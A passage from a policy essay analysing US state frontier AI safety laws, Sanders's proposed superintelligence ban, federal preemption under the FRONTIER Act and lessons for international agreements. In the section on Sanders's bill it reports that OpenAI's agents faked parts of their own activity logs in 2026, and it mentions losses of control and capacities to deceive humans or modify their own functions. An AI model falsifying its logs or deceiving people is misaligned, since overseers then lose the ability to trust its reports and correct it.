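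New York and Illinois also drew on earlier laws, so the three enacted laws are not independent tests of what legislatures will accept. Hochul's first draft copied SB 53 almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes New York's replacement text as "largely aligning" with California's act. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois modelled its law on the other two. Once a developer has written a framework for California, a similar law in another state requires little extra work, so the developer has less reason to fight it. The later votes therefore mainly show that legislators find it easy to extend a rule companies already obey. Illinois's audit is a partial exception, since legislators there added a duty that California and New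 York had both dropped.

Even comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 can't isolate the effect of dropping the ban, because SB 53 also dropped the audit and the court orders, cut the fines and applied its main duties to fewer companies. Any of these changes might have been enough to win over Newsom or quiet some of the opposition. The ban probably mattered, since Newsom complained about "stringent standards", but the legislature never sent him a bill that kept the ban and softened the rest.

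A fair test of Karnofsky's prediction would also need votes on an unconditional limit, and the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have held none. McNerney's proposed pause on self-improving AI could lead to such a vote. If California passed Becker's bill, whose strongest powers depend on a finding of danger, and rejected McNerney's, that would be better evidence for the prediction than any so far.

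Congress has passed neither Sanders's moratorium nor a conditional bill, so the difference between them has not yet affected whether a bill passes. One conditional bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 2938, would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, when only a few developers had frameworks. Its legislators voted to require developers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and to let the Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn. The promise not to proceed while risks are unacceptable appears only in the voluntary Code of Practice, which legislators did not vote on. The European record therefore shows that legislators accepted a regulator with the discretion to stop a model. This is some evidence that binding limits can pass, but not evidence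 about triggers. Legislators also accepted unconditional bans in the same Act, on certain uses of AI such as social scoring.

### Once models reach the thresholds

The argument that a trigger imposes no burden until danger appears was strongest in 2023, when no developer expected to meet the conditions for a pause within months. By September 2026 OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. It was the company's first model to reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, 2026). In November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

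A trigger set at those levels today would apply to existing models. Companies would have to meet the required safeguards immediately or withdraw products they already sell. They would oppose such a rule much as they would oppose a ban, and a sceptical legislator could no longer vote for it on the assumption that it would never apply. Setting the trigger higher would make the rule easier to pass again, but the law would then allow abilities that the companies once described as dangerous.

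The same events may also have made legislators more willing to accept the burden. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, but after the break-ins of 2026 his administration proposed mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown authority. Both effects are plausible, and California's next legislative session should give some idea of which is stronger.

### Whether disclosure leads to stronger law

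Defenders of the framework laws can reply that disclosure was only meant as a start. The order of events gives this some support. After SB 53, New York set a shorter reporting deadline, Illinois added audits, and California's December bills would go further. Wiener's press release also described New York as building on SB 53, although the original, stricter version of the RAISE Act passed three months before SB 53 did.

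The sequence looks less steady if it begins in 2024. California's legislature passed a ban and an audit requirement in SB 1047, then enacted a law with neither. New York dropped its audit requirement, passed a ban and then repealed it. Illinois's law brought back the audit requirement but not the ban. No committee has heard the strongest bills in the sequence. A single legislator can introduce a bill, and its provisions may not survive, as when the July 2025 version of SB 53 lost many of its stricter duties in two months.

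The disclosure laws also probably did not produce the evidence behind the new bills. California's incident rule did not clearly require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Hugging Face announced it themselves, and METR's reviews of Anthropic were voluntary. SB 53 probably helped in other ways. It gave California an office that receives reports, as well as legal definitions of terms such as "large frontier developer". AB 1 would amend that act, and having the definitions already in law makes drafting easier, but the political push seems to have come from the incidents.

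A weak law also has a downside, because it lets opponents of a stronger one argue that the state has already acted and should wait for results. So far this argument hasn't prevailed in California, where lawmakers introduced the December package less than a year after SB 53 took effect.

### The sponsors' call for a pacing agreement

The people who wrote the state laws do not appear to think them sufficient. On 3 September 2026, Alex Bores, Daniel Didech and Scott Wiener, with two Senate sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate an agreement on how fast to proceed. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls this a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that third parties could verify. It describes coordinated pacing efforts as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing"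 a catastrophe.

The five legislators turned to the companies because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not offer the agreement as a replacement for legislation. Each of them had carried a frontier safety bill into law, so their doubt that governments could keep up weakens the claim that disclosure will lead to strong limits in time.

The proposed agreement also reverses the logic of a trigger. An if-then commitment lets a company continue until a model becomes dangerous. Bores and colleagues wanted companies to restrain themselves now, until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to speed up. That would help because, throughout 2026, evaluators often could not say with confidence whether a model or a company had crossed a line. But the statement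 includes no method for measuring whether safety is ahead, which may be harder than measuring a single dangerous ability.

Verification would be difficult, as METR found at Anthropic, where the most informative evidence was also commercially sensitive. Companies that agree with competitors to slow down also risk an antitrust case. A law could require the same slowdown without that risk, which is one reason to want one even if every company is willing.

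### Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence

On the same day as the sponsors' statement, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled the bill on 23 September.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and need approval before public deployment. Individuals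 could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill contains several capability thresholds, though its sponsors call it a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would forbid systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. An if-then commitment lets a company continue once it has adequate safeguards. The bill appears to be stricter. Its sponsors' announcement says the new agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company would apparently have to remove the capability from the model rather than build protections around it.

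If the final list is worded as broadly as the description, the ban might also cover models that millions of people already use. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs in 2026, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that a capacity to deceive humans. If the ban did cover such models, a legislator who wanted only to rule out future superintelligence would be voting for something much closer to an immediate halt.

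The bill does bear out one of Karnofsky's expectations, that legislators would treat companies' voluntary policies as a minimum. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause under certain conditions, and presented the bill as a way to make them keep those promises. If a company later weakens its framework, critics can still cite the promise it made.

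Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, but the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, did not. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". His statement modestly supports the view that conditional limits attract people who would not back a ban, but it represents only one organisation. The bill's unpopularity in this Congress adds little evidence, because no comparable trigger has passed there either.

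### Opinion polls and campaign money

Most Americans favour some regulation of AI. *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of both Republicans and independents. The survey does not show which kind of law people prefer, because a respondent who supports "rules" could have in mind a requirement to publish a safety document or a power to shut down a laboratory.

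Americans have since grown more concerned about AI's effect on the environment. In a 2026 survey by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago, 53 percent were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41 percent a year earlier. This concern may build more support for Sanders's data-centre moratorium than for a rule about weapons tests. A blunt limit can draw on local grievances, such as new power lines and water use, that a capability trigger does not address.

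AI was still rarely the main issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). When voters broadly agree but are focused on other issues, organised interests have more influence over the details of a law. This may be why these widely popular laws ended up much weaker than their first drafts.

Those interests have spent money against the laws' sponsors. In November 2025, while Hochul was still negotiating over the RAISE Act, the political fund Leading the Future named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Leading the Future chose Bores when his bill still contained the ban, so we can't tell whether it would have spent as much against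 the author of a disclosure law. Legislators considering the December bills know at least that sponsoring such a law can attract well-funded opponents, and that some industry money supports safeguards.

### The threat of federal preemption

Federal action could stop the states' laws from developing further, because Congress can preempt, or override, state law by statute. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, and President Trump then asked Congress to try again to block them, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

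On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the task force to argue that required disclosures are compelled speech, or that one state's rules in effect govern developers nationwide. The speech argument particularly threatens framework laws, because they mostly require developers to publish documents.

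The main lawsuits so far challenged a different kind of law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both challenged it, but Colorado replaced the act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The suits therefore set no precedent, though they may have helped weaken the law. The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

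In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

Supporters of preemption are reasonably concerned about conflicting rules. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for a temporary block while Congress developed a single, predictable standard. But frontier safety rules conflict little so far, because a developer can use one framework for all three states.

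The most important bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, in June, would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, and the draft counted everything a developer does before deployment as development, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would therefore have blocked state rules on training and on much internal testing.

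More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, moved in that direction. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets,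 so the word "new" does not appear to spare existing laws.

In return, the bill would give the federal government a power that none of those laws gives a state. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. A developer that ignored an order could be fined $10 million a day, far more than any of the state fines.

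The largest developers would also have to hire federally licensed assessors. Unlike an Illinois auditor, an assessor would judge whether the company's protections were adequate as well as whether it followed its framework, and would send each report to the government and the company at the same time. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would give an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The test of adequacy is fairly loose, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with a profitable and useful model could argue that a small chance of disaster was worth taking.

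This bill is perhaps the best evidence that politicians in both parties can support a binding halt. It also suggests why states have found one harder to enact. Congress can offer companies a single national rule in exchange for accepting a stop order, whereas California can offer nothing comparable. But the bill has only six sponsors, well short of a majority. The order also depends on an official's finding of imminent danger, so a model that had crossed a developer's weapons threshold might not qualify until somebody showed signs of misusing it.

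Preemption on these terms would affect California's December bills unevenly. AB 1's embedded evaluators and wider incident reports fall within the three areas, so they would be at risk. Becker's monthly computing reports might count as transparency about risk, but his cap on computing power is a direct limit and does not obviously fall within any of them. The FRONTIER Act makes the Secretary's orders the only way for a *federal* body to restrict a model on these grounds, but it does not mention the states. California could argue that its own limits are therefore not preempted, though companies would answer that those limits interfere with the federal scheme.

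The wording may change again. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state rules but leave stronger ones in place. The current bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a new version is more likely to protect the states, but Trump could veto it.

### What countries could take from these laws

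Governments that want an agreement on dangerous AI could reuse much of the practical work without agreeing on how close the danger is. The EU Code provides a list of risks, a format for explaining a decision to release a model, and rules on how hard testers should try. The state laws provide workable definitions of which companies to cover. The incidents of 2026 show that a reporting rule should cover losses of control even when nobody is injured.

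The laws offer less help with enforcement. A court can fine a company that breaks SB 53, but no court has such authority over the United States and China. The EU comes closest to an international agreement, since 27 governments let one body, the AI Office, inspect and restrict models. But those governments already shared a court and a single market, and most of the companies concerned are foreign. The United States would give up much more by accepting an outside inspector at OpenAI than most European governments did by accepting the AI Office.

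Letting each developer write its own thresholds would be a poor model for rival countries, because each government would want to know that the other side's companies could not quietly raise a threshold just before a launch. In Seoul in 2024, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, but two and a half years later every enacted law still relies on the companies' own. Test results are also easy to dispute, and they are hard to share because they may reveal commercial methods and military abilities. Countries may find it easier to count chips and electricity. If so, and if Becker's bill passes, California's experience with monthly computing reports would be more useful to them than its experience with frameworks.

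What others do may matter most to countries, as it does to companies. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quoted the heads of two leading developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A domestic capability trigger does not resolve that objection, because it binds a country's own companies whether or not a rival has stopped.

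The state laws are also a weak basis for international commitments, because American states cannot make treaties and a foreign government would hesitate to rely on a California rule that Congress might override. In September 2026, as Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Earlier that week, Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.
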